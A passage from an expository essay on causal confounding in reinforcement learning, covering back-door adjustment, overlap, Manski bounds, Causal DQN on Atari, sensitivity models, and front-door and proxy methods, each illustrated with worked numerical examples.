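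E[Y|s,do(x)] = Σᵤ P(u|s,do(x)) × E[Y|s,u,do(x)]

The environment draws U before the agent acts, so imposing an action cannot change it, and P(u|s,do(x)) = P(u|s). Once s and u are fixed, no hidden common cause of the action and the reward remains, so it makes no difference whether the demonstrator chose x or someone imposed it. This means that E[Y|s,u,do(x)] = E[Y|s,x,u]. Substituting both gives the *back-door adjustment*:

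E[Y|s,do(x)] = Σᵤ P(u|s) × E[Y|s,x,u]

The name refers to the path X ← U → Y, which enters the action X from behind. Holding U fixed closes this path. Every term on the right-hand side can be estimated from a dataset that includes U. In the coin example, action 1 earned 0 in the rounds where the coin showed 0 and 1 in the rounds where it showed 1. Each side comes up half the time, so the adjusted figure is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is what an agent that cannot see the coin earns on average.

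The dataset does not have to contain every hidden influence. Wang and colleagues require only a recorded part of the confounder that closes all the back-door paths. They apply the same weighting to the next state, and use it to adjust the Bellman equation, which computes the value of an action from its reward and the values of the states that may follow:

Q(s,x) = Σᵤ P(u|s) × {E[Y|s,x,u] + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,x,u) × V(s′)}

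This form suits confounders that are drawn afresh at each step. If U persists across steps, the weights also depend on earlier events, so Kim and colleagues estimate their quantities from the whole recorded history. They write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work on reinforcement learning had studied precisely this setting. Wang and colleagues had already considered confounders that a dataset partly records and an online agent cannot see, but their agent continues to learn online, whereas Kim and colleagues' method uses only the dataset.

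Schulte and Poupart also describe the adjustment, but they doubt that it is useful for offline learning because the learner lacks the hidden variables in the formula. They suggest that the athlete might calculate the adjusted probability and tell the learner. The adjustment has a more ordinary use in the hotline and the clinical tool, where the learner has the variable during training and loses it only at deployment.

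Coston and colleagues report that developers commonly discard such features before training. Discarding them brings back the full confounding gap, which is 0.4 for each action in the coin example. If staff gave protective services mainly to high-risk families, the families without services would mostly be low-risk. A model trained on their outcomes would underestimate the danger of leaving a new family without help. Guessing the missing feature from the available ones does not help, because the guess adds no information beyond those features.

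With many features, a table of averages is impractical, so Coston and colleagues use two stages. The first model predicts an action's outcome from all the recorded features. The second predicts the first model's output from only the features that will be available later. Their preferred version also estimates how likely the demonstrator was to take the action, and uses that estimate to correct the first model's errors. Up to a constant factor, the bound on the error from the first stage is then the product of the mean squared errors of the first model and the estimated action probability, which is 0.01 if both are 0.1.

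Kim and colleagues instead reweight the recorded runs. They divide the probability of each recorded action under the new policy by its probability under the behaviour policy, then multiply these ratios over the steps of a run to get its weight. The new policy may use only the features available later, but the behaviour policy's probability must take U into account. Suppose the new policy always plays 1 in the coin example. Rounds where the coin and action are both 1 get a weight of 1/0.9. They make up 45% of all rounds and earn 1 each, so they contribute 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. Rounds where action 1 missed the coin get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 but earn nothing, so the estimate is 0.5. If the learner ignored U and divided by the average probability of 0.5, it would get 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, the same wrong answer as before.

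Because the dataset contains U, the learner can also estimate how much observing U online would be worth. Kim and colleagues train one policy with U and one without it on half of the data, then compare their estimated values on the other half. They recommend buying a sensor if the gain from it exceeds its cost. Their statistical test assumes that the difference between the two policies' scores varies from run to run. This assumption can fail in the clearest case of a feature not worth buying, when both policies always choose the same actions. In the clinic, this would happen if both prescribed treatment 0 to everyone.

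### The overlap condition

Back-door adjustment requires *overlap* (also called positivity), which means that for every value of U that occurs in a state, the demonstrator must sometimes have taken the action in question. Evaluating a single policy requires overlap only for the actions that policy would take. Coston et al. and Kim et al. assume overlap for every action, with a minimum probability greater than zero.

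Suppose the demonstrator in the coin example now always matches the coin. The dataset then has no rounds in which the demonstrator took action 1 when the coin showed 0, so E[Y|X=1,U=0] is an unknown value, m. The adjustment gives 0.5 × m + 0.5 × 1, which could be anything from 0.5 to 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Recording the coin does not narrow this range, and neither would a million more rounds from this demonstrator. An agent that could see the coin would not need to know m, because it could match the coin as the demonstrator did.

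The hockey example also fails the overlap condition, because its injured players never shoot. Schulte and Poupart calculate the 1/4 success rate of an imposed shot as 1/2 × 1/2 for healthy players plus 1/2 × 0 for injured ones. The zero comes from the example's scoring rule and could not come from match records. A coach with complete health data but without that rule would still not know how often injured players would score if made to shoot.

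Overlap can also be too weak to be useful, because a demonstrator who rarely makes mistakes leaves little evidence about what an agent without U would earn. A demonstrator who matches the coin 99.9% of the time makes about one mistake in 1,000 rounds, and about half of these mistakes are with action 1. The learner would have to estimate half of the adjusted value from about one round in every 2,000. The problem gets worse in longer tasks. Part of the error bound by Kim and colleagues can grow by a factor of 1/η with every step, where η is the smallest probability that the demonstrator gives to any action. With η = 0.1, as in the original coin example, that factor reaches ten billion after ten steps. The bound describes the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller.

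## Why is an agent's own experience usually free of confounding?

In the coin example, an agent that cannot see the coin can learn from its own play that each action earns 0.5 on average. The coin still affects every reward, but it does not influence this agent's actions, so it does not confound the agent's data.

An online agent chooses its actions from its own observations, so the policy that generates the data has the same inputs as the policy being trained. Schulte and Poupart call this condition *observation-equivalence*. They argue that it implies action sufficiency, which means that the learner observes every direct cause of the recorded actions. The conditional probabilities in the data then equal the interventional ones.

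An action and a reward can be correlated because the action affects the reward, because the reward affects the action, or because something else affects both. The reward comes after the action, so it cannot affect the action. If the learner holds every shared cause fixed, any remaining correlation is due to the action's effect on the reward.

### Proof of the key lemma

Let C be a set of observed variables that includes every direct cause of the action X. Let W be all the other variables apart from X and the result Y. The lemma is

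P(y|c, X=x) = P(y|c, do(X=x))

As in the three-variable case, the probability of all the variables together is a product with one factor per variable, and removing the arrows into X strikes out the action's factor. Here that factor is P(x|pa), where pa stands for the values of the direct causes. The distributions before and after the intervention therefore differ by that factor alone:

P(w, y, c, x) = P(w, y, c|do(x)) × P(x|pa)

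A conditional probability is a ratio of two sums of such terms:

P(y|c, x) = Σ_w P(w, y, c, x) / Σ_w,y′ P(w, y′, c, x)

We now substitute the first equation into the second. All the direct causes belong to C, so P(x|pa) is the same in every term. It therefore comes out of both sums and cancels, leaving P(y|c, do(x)). If a direct cause belonged to W instead, the factor would vary from term to term and would not cancel. This is also why the demonstrator's factor stayed inside the sum over u in the CMDP formula.

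The factor must also be greater than zero, which is the overlap condition again. C may also contain observed variables that are not direct causes, because the factor still cancels.

Schulte and Poupart extend the lemma from single steps to whole tasks by applying it to both the reward and the next observation. Every term in the Bellman equation is then the same whether one conditions on the action or imposes it, so the Q-values (the average returns after each action) are the same too. The observations here include whatever the agent remembers of its history. The result holds for any policy that uses the same observations, and the agent does not need to know the causal diagram.

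### The athlete and the coach

In the hockey example, the lemma holds for one learner but not for another. The player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and the goalie is healthy half the time.

| Learner | Known besides the shot | Observed shots that score | Imposed shots that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete | close to the goal, healthy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coach with match records | close to the goal | 1/2 | 1/4 |

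The athlete knows both causes of the decision to shoot. Only the goalie's health is uncertain to the athlete, and its probability is the same whether the athlete chose the shot or someone else ordered it. The coach's two figures differ because an imposed shot, unlike an observed one, doesn't prove that the player is healthy.

This also explains why, in the previous section, conditional probabilities gave a value of 1/3 for the averaged policy, while interventional probabilities gave the true value of 1/6.

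When the coach ordered his players to shoot whenever they got close, he got the right figure because his orders depended only on position, which he could see. His new data were action sufficient for him, although he still knew nothing about anyone's health.

The athlete never shoots when injured, so the data still lack overlap, but exploration can fix this. Under an *ε-greedy* policy, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows its current policy. With ε = 0.1, an injured athlete close to the goal would shoot 5% of the time and learn that these shots never score. The random choices do not introduce confounding, because their source has no effect on the goalie.

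### When a replay buffer is safe

A replay buffer mixes actions from many versions of the agent's policy, so the policy version is an additional cause of the action. This usually doesn't cause confounding, because the version has no further effect on the result once the learner conditions on the action and everything the agent had observed and done up to that point.

An agent's own experience can become confounded if the environment drifts during training. For example, both actions might succeed 20% of the time in the first week and 80% in the second, while the agent plays action 1 in 90% of the first week's rounds and 10% of the second week's. In the pooled buffer, action 1 then has a success rate of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%, while action 0 has a rate of 74%. Adding a column for the week would show that the actions are equally good.

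Memory creates another exception. Suppose a screen shows the coin and then goes blank before the agent plays. In 90% of rounds, an agent with memory plays the side it saw, and in the rest it explores by playing the other side. For each play, the buffer stores the current observation, the action and the reward. A new version without memory trains on these rows. It estimates that each action earns 0.9 on average when the screen is blank, but it earns an average of 0.5 when it plays.

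All of this experience is the agent's own, but the old version's actions had two direct causes, the blank screen and the memory of the coin, and the new version conditions only on the screen. The lemma therefore doesn't apply. Storing whole sequences solves the problem, because a learner with memory can then condition on the earlier screen, and a learner without memory can use the recorded coin in a back-door adjustment, which gives the correct 0.5.

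Ignoring the history can also cause errors when the old policy had no memory, as the earlier drug example showed.

Extra sensors have the same effect as memory. If designers remove a depth camera halfway through a robot's training, the older data in the buffer is like an offline dataset from a demonstrator that saw more than the robot now does. Adding a sensor doesn't cause this problem, because the new observations still include everything that influenced the old actions.

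### When someone else can override the agent

An override may give the action a cause that the agent never observes. For example, a safety driver may override the agent because of a cyclist outside the camera's view. In a version of the coin example, an agent that can't see the coin picks sides at random, and a supervisor who can see it corrects half of the wrong picks before they take effect. There are several ways to estimate the reward for action 1 from the agent's experience.

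| Rounds included in the average | Estimated reward |
|---|---|
| Action 1 took effect | 0.75 |
| The agent picked 1 | 0.75 |
| The agent picked 1 and the supervisor did not intervene | 0.67 |
| The agent picked 1 while the supervisor was away | 0.50 |

The first estimate is confounded, because the coin influences both the supervisor's corrections and the reward. The second is a valid causal estimate, but of the effect of picking 1 with a supervisor present. Discarding the corrected rounds does not solve the problem, because it removes half of the agent's wrong picks and none of its right ones. To learn what it would earn alone, the agent needs rounds where the supervisor is absent for reasons unrelated to the coin.

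One could reasonably call the data in all of these exceptions online. A better test is whether the learner could execute the policy that generated the data, which is the question Schulte and Poupart put first in 2025. It is better because it detects a missing memory, a missing sensor or a better-informed supervisor.

### What if the agent does not know why it acts?

The argument assumes that an agent observes the causes of its own actions. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a casino where this assumption fails. Whether a gambler is drunk and whether the machine is blinking together determine which of two slot machines, M1 or M2, the gambler is inclined to play. The gamblers do not know that these factors influence them, but the casino does and sets the chance of winning based on them.

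| Gambler | Blinking | Inclination | M1 pays | M2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | No | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Yes | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | No | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Yes | M1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. State inspectors pay gamblers to play a machine chosen at random and find that both machines pay 30%, exactly the legal minimum. A gambler who always goes against their inclination would win (50 + 50 + 40 + 40)/4 = 45% of the time.

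A gambler who learns from natural play therefore has confounded data about the machines, even though all of it is first-hand. Randomising removes the confounding, but it also discards the gambler's inclination, which is evidence about the hidden factors. Standard bandit algorithms have the same limitation because they choose a machine without regard to what the gambler was about to do. Their estimate of 30% for each machine is correct but provides no basis for choosing between them.

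Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl instead condition on the intended action. If a gambler is about to play x, the best choice is the machine a that maximises

E[Y_a | intended action = x]

where Y_a is the reward that would follow from playing a. When a equals x, records of natural play provide this average. When a differs from x, the experimenter can interrupt gamblers just before they play, note their intention, and randomise separately among those with the same intention.

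With two machines, algebra can replace this experiment. Half of all gamblers are inclined to play M1, and they win 15% of the time on it. If q is the chance that the others would win on M1, the inspectors' result gives 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, so q = 0.45. With three or more machines, the same equation has several unknowns. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee write in their introduction to causal reinforcement learning that no combination of observations and ordinary experiments determines such figures without further assumptions, which is true in general but not for two actions.

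The casino example is consistent with the lemma. Once the gambler pauses to consider the intention, the hidden factors influence the intention, and only the intention influences the final action. The intention is then an observed direct cause of the action, so conditioning on it restores action sufficiency. Conditioning on most other context variables would not, because the hidden factors could still affect the action without acting through those variables.

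Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested the idea in simulations of 1,000 plays, repeated 1,000 times. Every simulated player used Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that chooses each machine with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. The researchers measured *regret*, the expected reward lost compared with a player who knows the hidden factors and always picks the better machine.

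| Player | Regret in the casino | Regret with other payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Uses the inclination as an input | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Also uses records of natural play | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The first figure is close to what the payouts imply. A player who ignores the inclination earns 0.30 per play when 0.45 is possible, which is a shortfall of about 150 over 1,000 plays. In the second set of payouts, M1 looks much better than M2 in natural play (40% against 15%), but M2 is slightly better under randomisation (37.5% against 35%). Going against the inclination is again the best policy and still wins 45% of the time.

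Most of the improvement came from simply using the inclination. The further gain in the last row depends on accurate records of natural play, which the simulation provided from the start. The player in that row also gave extra weight to whichever arm was ahead, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the records alone.

Schulte and Poupart reply that a computer program, unlike a gambler, is unlikely to be opaque to itself, because its interface defines its possible inputs and therefore the causes of its outputs. This argument is convincing for a program that chooses its own actions and records all of its inputs. A tentative action computed from those inputs contains no further information about U, so conditioning on it doesn't help. There are unusual exceptions, such as a program whose exploration noise comes from the same random seed as the simulator's hidden events.

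The reply is weaker when a person proposes the action. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe a system that decides when a shop should reorder stock. An autonomous version uses only the stock level, while a semi-autonomous version also uses the manager's intended decision. The manager may be reacting, even if poorly, to demand that the system cannot observe. In their invented shop, following the manager's intention earns an average of 0.1 per step and doing the opposite earns 0.9.

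Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best policy that uses the intended action is never worse than the best policy that ignores it. The two are equally good if there is no unobserved confounding. The result extends from bandits to CMDPs, where the learner adds the intended action to the state and can then use standard planning methods. Because a system that needs a person's input at every step is less autonomous, they also study how to plan with a limit on how often the system may ask for that input.

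### Questions that need hindsight

Even with unconfounded experience, an agent can ask what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a healthy player close to the goal passes instead of shooting, then asks whether a shot would have scored. The player can answer with a probability of 1/2, the usual success rate of shots in that situation. Schulte and Poupart call this a *what-if* question and prove that under action sufficiency, the answer is the ordinary conditional probability. The pass adds no information because the player already knew everything that led to it.

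The same fact is informative to the coach. A player who is close to the goal and does not shoot must be injured, so the answer for that player is 0. If the coach knew only that the player was close, the answer would be 1/4.

A *hindsight* question also takes the outcome into account, as in "The shot failed; what if I had passed?" Suppose the player passes, the team keeps the puck, and the player scores with the next shot. The goal shows that the goalie is injured, so the probability that shooting instead of passing would have scored rises from 1/2 to 1. This inference requires a causal model that includes the scoring rule and the assumption that the goalie's health did not change between the pass and the shot.

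The agent cannot learn such a model from its own experience alone, as two versions of the coin example show. In the original, the agent wins if its action matches the coin. In the other, the result depends only on the coin. A blind agent wins half the time with either action in both versions, so its records look the same however long it plays. But if action 0 has just failed, action 1 would have won in the first version and lost in the second. The agent's records cannot show which would have happened, because each round reveals the result of only one action.

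A blind agent does not need to know which version it is in to choose its next action, because both actions earn 0.5 on average in both versions. The difference matters for working out whether a particular decision caused a particular failure, and for training methods that add imagined experience to real data. Sun and colleagues (2024), cited by Schulte and Poupart, used a learned causal model to estimate where a recorded step would have led if the agent had acted differently. Adding these imagined steps to the training data helped the agent learn a good policy faster.

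## Can the offline dataset alone reveal what the online agent will earn?

In general, the dataset alone cannot reveal the online agent's average reward, because two environments can produce the same dataset but give the agent different average rewards. Computing a single figure requires knowledge from outside the dataset. Without it, an analyst can at most compute a range that contains the agent's average reward.

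### Two worlds with the same data

As noted in the first section, a world without a hidden coin could produce the same data as the coin example. These two worlds are enough to prove that the offline dataset alone cannot reveal what the online agent will earn. The matching world is the original coin example. In the generous world, which has no hidden coin, the demonstrator picks actions at random, and either action earns 1 with probability 0.9.

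| Action X | Reward Y | Matching world | Generous world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

An agent that cannot see the coin averages a reward of 0.5 in the matching world and 0.9 in the generous world, whatever it plays. The rounds are independent, and each kind of round has the same probability in both worlds, so any particular dataset is equally likely in both. Any method of estimating from a dataset will therefore produce the same estimates with the same probabilities in both worlds.

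No estimate can be less than 0.2 away from both 0.5 and 0.9, so the chances of coming that close to the true value in the matching world and in the generous world add up to at most 1. In at least one of the worlds, then, the method is wrong by 0.2 or more at least half the time. This argument holds for any number of rounds. In statistical terms, the agent's value is not *identifiable*, and Li and colleagues stress in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* that this is true "regardless of the sample size".

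The same data can also leave open which action is better. Suppose the demonstrator always plays the side the coin shows, and this earns 1 with probability 0.9. Playing 1 when the coin shows 0 would always earn 1, while playing 0 when the coin shows 1 would always earn 0. The dataset is the same as before because the demonstrator never goes against the coin. But always playing 1 would earn 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95 on average, and always playing 0 would earn 0.45. Swapping the roles of the two actions gives another environment with the same data and the opposite ranking.

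### Why conservative offline methods do not help

Conservative methods address poor coverage rather than confounding. Liao and colleagues describe the usual method, pessimism. The learner keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, computes each policy's value under the least favourable of these models, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. If an action hardly occurs in the data, many different models of its effects fit, so its worst case is bad and the learner tends to avoid it.

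In the coin example, a million rounds include about 500,000 with action 1. The standard error of their average reward is √(0.9 × 0.1/500,000), or about 0.0004. A pessimistic learner that treats these rounds as free of confounding would conclude that action 1 earns at least about 0.899, but the true figure for a blind agent is 0.5. Pessimism allows for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, but the confounding gap of 0.4 does not shrink. Liao and colleagues therefore remove the confounding by other methods and use pessimism only for the remaining sampling error.

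### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski worked out what remains knowable when part of the evidence is missing. Let Yₓ be the reward that a round would have brought if someone had imposed action x, and let P(¬x) be the probability that the demonstrator took some other action. The effect of imposing x then splits into two parts:

E[Y|do(x)] = P(x) × E[Yₓ|X=x] + P(¬x) × E[Yₓ|X≠x]

In the rounds where the demonstrator took x anyway, imposing x would have changed nothing, so E[Yₓ|X=x] is the recorded average E[Y|x]. The dataset contains no information about E[Yₓ|X≠x]. But if every reward lies between a and b, this average does too, so

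P(x) × E[Y|x] + P(¬x) × a ≤ E[Y|do(x)] ≤ P(x) × E[Y|x] + P(¬x) × b

For action 1 in the coin example, the lower bound is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45 and the upper bound is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. The worlds with opposite rankings reach these two bounds, so no method can narrow the range without further information. The range's width is P(¬x) × (b − a), where P(¬x) is how often the demonstrator chose other actions. With ten equally frequent actions, each range would cover 90% of the scale from a to b.

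Data from a second demonstrator can narrow the bounds. Suppose the second demonstrator sees the same kind of coin but matches it only 10% of the time. Action 1 then has an average reward of 0.1 in the new dataset, and its bounds are 0.05 and 0.55. The true value must lie within both demonstrators' ranges, so it is between 0.45 and 0.55. Li and colleagues combine datasets in the same way, taking the lowest of several upper bounds. This is valid only if both demonstrators faced the same environment.

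The second dataset helps because the two demonstrators used the coin very differently. It also rules out the generous world, where the second demonstrator would have earned 0.9 as well. Data from a demonstrator who ignored the coin would give bounds of 0.25 and 0.75, which would narrow the original range only to 0.45 to 0.75. If the learner knew that this demonstrator had ignored the coin, it would not need bounds, because the recorded average of 0.5 would be the right answer.

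Correct bounds can still lead to the worse choice, as the hypothetical clinic from the first section shows. Physicians there gave treatment 1 to 80% of patients and treatment 0 to the rest.

| | Recovery in the data | Manski's bounds | Recovery if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0% | 0% to 80% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 37.5% | 30% to 50% | 30% |

A learner that picks the highest lower bound chooses treatment 1, although treatment 0 is better. It still gets the 30% recovery rate that the lower bound guarantees.

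### From one step to many

In a longer task, the missing evidence concerns the next state as well as the reward. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Li and colleagues extend the lower bound to such tasks with what they call the Causal Bellman Optimality Equation. Write L(s,x) for the lower bound on the return after action x in state s, and V(s) for the largest L(s,x) over the actions. Then

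L(s,x) = P(x|s) × {E[Y|s,x] + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,x) × V(s′)} + P(¬x|s) × {a + γ min_s′ V(s′)}

The first pair of braces contains the ordinary Bellman calculation with the recorded rewards and next states, weighted by P(x|s), the share of visits to s in which the demonstrator took x. For the remaining visits, the equation uses the lowest possible reward, a, followed by a move to the worst state. The upper bound replaces a with b and the minimum with a maximum, and the next section uses it to speed up online learning.

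A policy that always picks the action with the highest L earns at least V(s) from state s, provided that the confounders are drawn anew at each step. If they persist, this guarantee can fail. Suppose a single coin flip decides which of two rooms contains a prize. The demonstrator sees the coin, walks to the room with the prize and opens the only box there. In the data, opening the box in either room always yields a reward of 1. Since each room offers only one action, the equation gives each room a value of exactly 1. Even the worst next state is then worth 1, so the lower bound for walking to either room is also 1 (with no discounting). But an agent that cannot see the coin finds the prize only half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average.

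The error arises because the demonstrator's visits to a room are evidence about the coin. If the environment drew a new U after each step, how an agent reached a room would carry no information about the box's contents.

The bounds can also become very loose over a long horizon. Suppose an agent must cross a bridge of ten planks, earning 1 at the far end and nothing if it falls. Stepping forward is always safe, while the other action always ends in a fall. On each plank, the demonstrator steps forward half the time. The equation allows that stepping forward might have failed in the other half, so the bound halves at every plank. For an agent that always steps forward, the lower bound on the chance of crossing is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, when the true chance is 100%. This happens even if the demonstrator chose at random and the data contain no confounding.

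If the demonstrator stepped forward 99% of the time, the lower bound would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The bound is therefore most useful when the demonstrator is good and their actions are nearly predictable from the visible state. Back-door adjustment, which an earlier section described for datasets that record U, instead needs a demonstrator who tries every action often enough.

### Causal DQN

Li and colleagues build the lower bound into a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that takes a game screen as input and estimates the return of each action. For every recorded step, an ordinary DQN moves its estimate for the recorded action towards a target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next screen. Their version, Causal DQN, updates the estimates for all actions:

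target for the recorded action = y + γ max_x′ Q(s′,x′)

target for every other action = a + γ min_s′ max_x′ Q(s′,x′)

Over many visits to a state, an action receives the ordinary target in a share P(x|s) of them and the worst-case target in the rest, so the average target matches the equation for L. In the coin example, the target for action 1 is the recorded reward in half the rounds and 0 in the other half, so it averages 0.45. Finding the worst of all possible screens is impractical, so the program draws screens at random and uses the one with the lowest estimated value. If the sample misses the worst screen, the target can be too high to be a lower bound.

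Li and colleagues tested Causal DQN on twelve Atari video games. The demonstrator was a strong pre-trained agent with memory that saw the whole screen. The learners saw a screen with parts hidden, such as the opponent and score in Pong, or the right half of the ring in Boxing. Causal DQN learned only from the demonstrator's play. Li and colleagues compared it with an ordinary DQN trained on the same kind of data, a version of that DQN with memory, and an ordinary DQN that learned by playing with the masked screen. Each agent trained for a million steps, and the scores are averages over five runs.

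| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrator's data | Causal DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |
| Road Runner | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 27,414 |

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal DQN averaged 1.04 over the twelve games. The DQN that learned from its own play averaged 0.13, and the two that used the demonstrator's data averaged 0.10 and 0.09. Causal DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games, including Gopher, in which a farmer defends carrots from a burrowing animal. The demonstrator followed the animal as it moved through its tunnel. Causal DQN could not see the tunnel, so it waited near the centre and moved only when the animal was digging its way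 out.

Causal DQN learned to play well from data from which an ordinary DQN learned very little, but the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from handling confounding. A strong demonstrator rarely makes bad moves, so an ordinary DQN has little evidence about them and may overestimate them. Causal DQN assigns low values to rare actions, which would help with this problem even without confounding. It was compared only with ordinary DQNs, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. A conservative offline method or an agent that copied the demonstrator would have been a more informative competitor.

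The games were also favourable because Li and colleagues hid features that the demonstrator looked at but did not need to win, so the learners may have lost little by not seeing them. The DQN that played for itself was stuck at first, but it usually began to improve after about three million steps.

The theory also does not guarantee the lower bound in these tests, because the hidden variable is not drawn independently at each step. An opponent's position in one frame largely determines its position in the next. The scores measure how well the policies play, not how accurately the bounds predict their returns.

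### Sensitivity models

Manski's bounds allow the hidden variable to influence the demonstrator without limit, while the assumption of no unobserved confounding allows no influence at all. A *sensitivity model* sets a limit in between. The most common version compares the odds of an action when U is known with its odds when U is unknown:

1/Λ ≤ [π_b(x|s,u)/(1 − π_b(x|s,u))] / [μ(x|s)/(1 − μ(x|s))] ≤ Λ

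Here π_b is the demonstrator's policy, and μ, which we can estimate from the dataset, is that policy averaged over U. When Λ = 1, U does not influence the action. In the coin example, the odds of action 1 are 1 to 1 under μ, but under π_b they are 9 to 1 when the coin shows 1 and 1 to 9 when it shows 0, so the true Λ is 9.

The limit narrows the range because it restricts the weights on the recorded rounds. As an earlier section explained, dividing each reward for action 1 by π_b(1|u) would give the correct value if π_b were known. With Λ = 4, this probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so the weights 1/π_b(1|u) lie between 1.25 and 5. They must also average 2, because action 1 fills half the dataset but must represent all of it. For the lower bound, the failures, which make up 10% of the rounds with action 1, get the maximum weight of 5. Each success then gets a weight of (2 − 0.1 × 5)/0.9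 = 1.67, so the bound is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.67 = 0.75. The same calculation for other limits gives the following ranges.

| Limit Λ | Range for action 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.50 to 0.94 |
| None | 0.45 to 0.95 |

An analyst who chose Λ = 4 would get a range that looks cautious but excludes the true value of 0.5. The analyst could not detect this mistake from the dataset, because the matching world (Λ = 9) and the generous world (Λ = 1) produce the same data.

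The limit therefore needs a justification from outside the dataset. The best justification is knowledge of how the demonstrator chose. If a protocol gave each of two treatments at least a 20% chance for every patient, and doctors used both equally often overall, Λ could not exceed 4. A weaker justification comes from comparing U with recorded variables. For example, one can remove blood pressure from a medical dataset, see how much this changes the estimated odds of treatment, and assume that U matters no more than that. This assumption may be wrong, because a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient may affect the choice of treatment more than any recorded variable does.

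One can also leave Λ unspecified and calculate how large it must be before a decision changes. If an alternative to action 1 reliably earns 0.7, action 1 remains the better choice for any Λ below 5. Somebody who knows the demonstrator can then judge whether an influence that strong is plausible. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* adds a sensitivity model to the Bellman calculation, so that the worst case allowed by Λ applies at every step.

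### Front-door variables

Recording certain variables can narrow the range to a single value. One example is a *front-door variable* M, which lies between the action and its result. The action must affect the result only through M, and the hidden variable must not influence M directly.

Suppose half of all patients are severe cases and half are mild, and doctors prescribe a pill to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The dataset omits severity but records the level of the drug in the blood. This level is high in 90% of patients with a prescription and 10% of those without one, whatever their severity. Without a high level, 20% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones recover, and a high level raises both rates by 30 percentage points. The dataset then shows these recovery rates.

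| | High drug level | Low drug level | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| No prescription | 82% | 52% | 55% |

The pill appears useless because doctors gave it mainly to the sicker patients. The front-door formula corrects this in two stages:

P(y|do(x)) = Σₘ P(m|x) × Σₓ′ P(x′) × P(y|m,x′)

The inner sum gives the effect of the drug level on recovery. It takes the recovery rate at each level separately for patients with and without the prescription, then averages over these two equally large groups. The result is 70% for a high level and 40% for a low one. The outer sum weights these rates by the probability of each level given the prescription. If everyone received the pill, 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67% would recover, compared with 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 40% = 43% if nobody did.

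The method fails if the action also works in some other way. If the pill helped another 10% of patients through reassurance alone, the true gain would be 34 points, but the formula would still give 24. It also fails if severe illness impairs absorption, because severity would then influence the drug level directly.

### Proxies

A *proxy* is a recorded variable that carries information about U without being U. One noisy proxy is usually not enough, but two can be if they are noisy for unrelated reasons.

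Suppose the coin example's dataset also contains readings A and B from two sensors, each matching the coin 80% of the time. Once the coin and the action are fixed, reading A must give no further information about reading B or the reward. Reading B must be unrelated to the action once the coin is fixed. The rounds with action 1 then look like this:

| Reading A | Average reward | Share with B = 1 |
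|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.973 | 78.4% |
| 0 | 0.692 | 61.5% |

The learner looks for a score h(B) whose average equals the average reward in both rows:

0.784 × h(1) + 0.216 × h(0) = 0.973

0.615 × h(1) + 0.385 × h(0) = 0.692

The solution is h(1) = 4/3 and h(0) = −1/3. B reads 1 in half of the dataset, so the average of h is 0.5, which is what a blind agent earns with action 1. The learner can calculate this without knowing the coin or the accuracy of the sensors.

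The equations have a unique solution only if the proxies vary enough with U. If the sensors guessed at random, the two rows would be identical. If they matched the coin 51% of the time, h(1) and h(0) would differ by 50, and solving the equations would greatly amplify small sampling errors. A proxy with two values also cannot distinguish three values of U.

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) apply this idea to learning a model of the environment that an agent can use to plan. They use the visible states at the previous and current steps as proxies for the hidden variable. They point out that this cannot work if the confounder is drawn afresh at each step, because earlier states then contain no information about the current U. Their method therefore needs confounders that persist across steps, which invalidates the Causal Bellman Optimality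 Equation.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos tested their method on a simulated intensive care unit. Over nine hours, a doctor chooses one of three treatment intensities for a patient in one of four visible health states. The doctor also knows the patient's risk level, low or high, which never changes and is not in the dataset. They report a return about 1.4% higher than that of a naive learner that averaged the data, estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. Their model also predicted the distribution of health states more accurately from the second step on.

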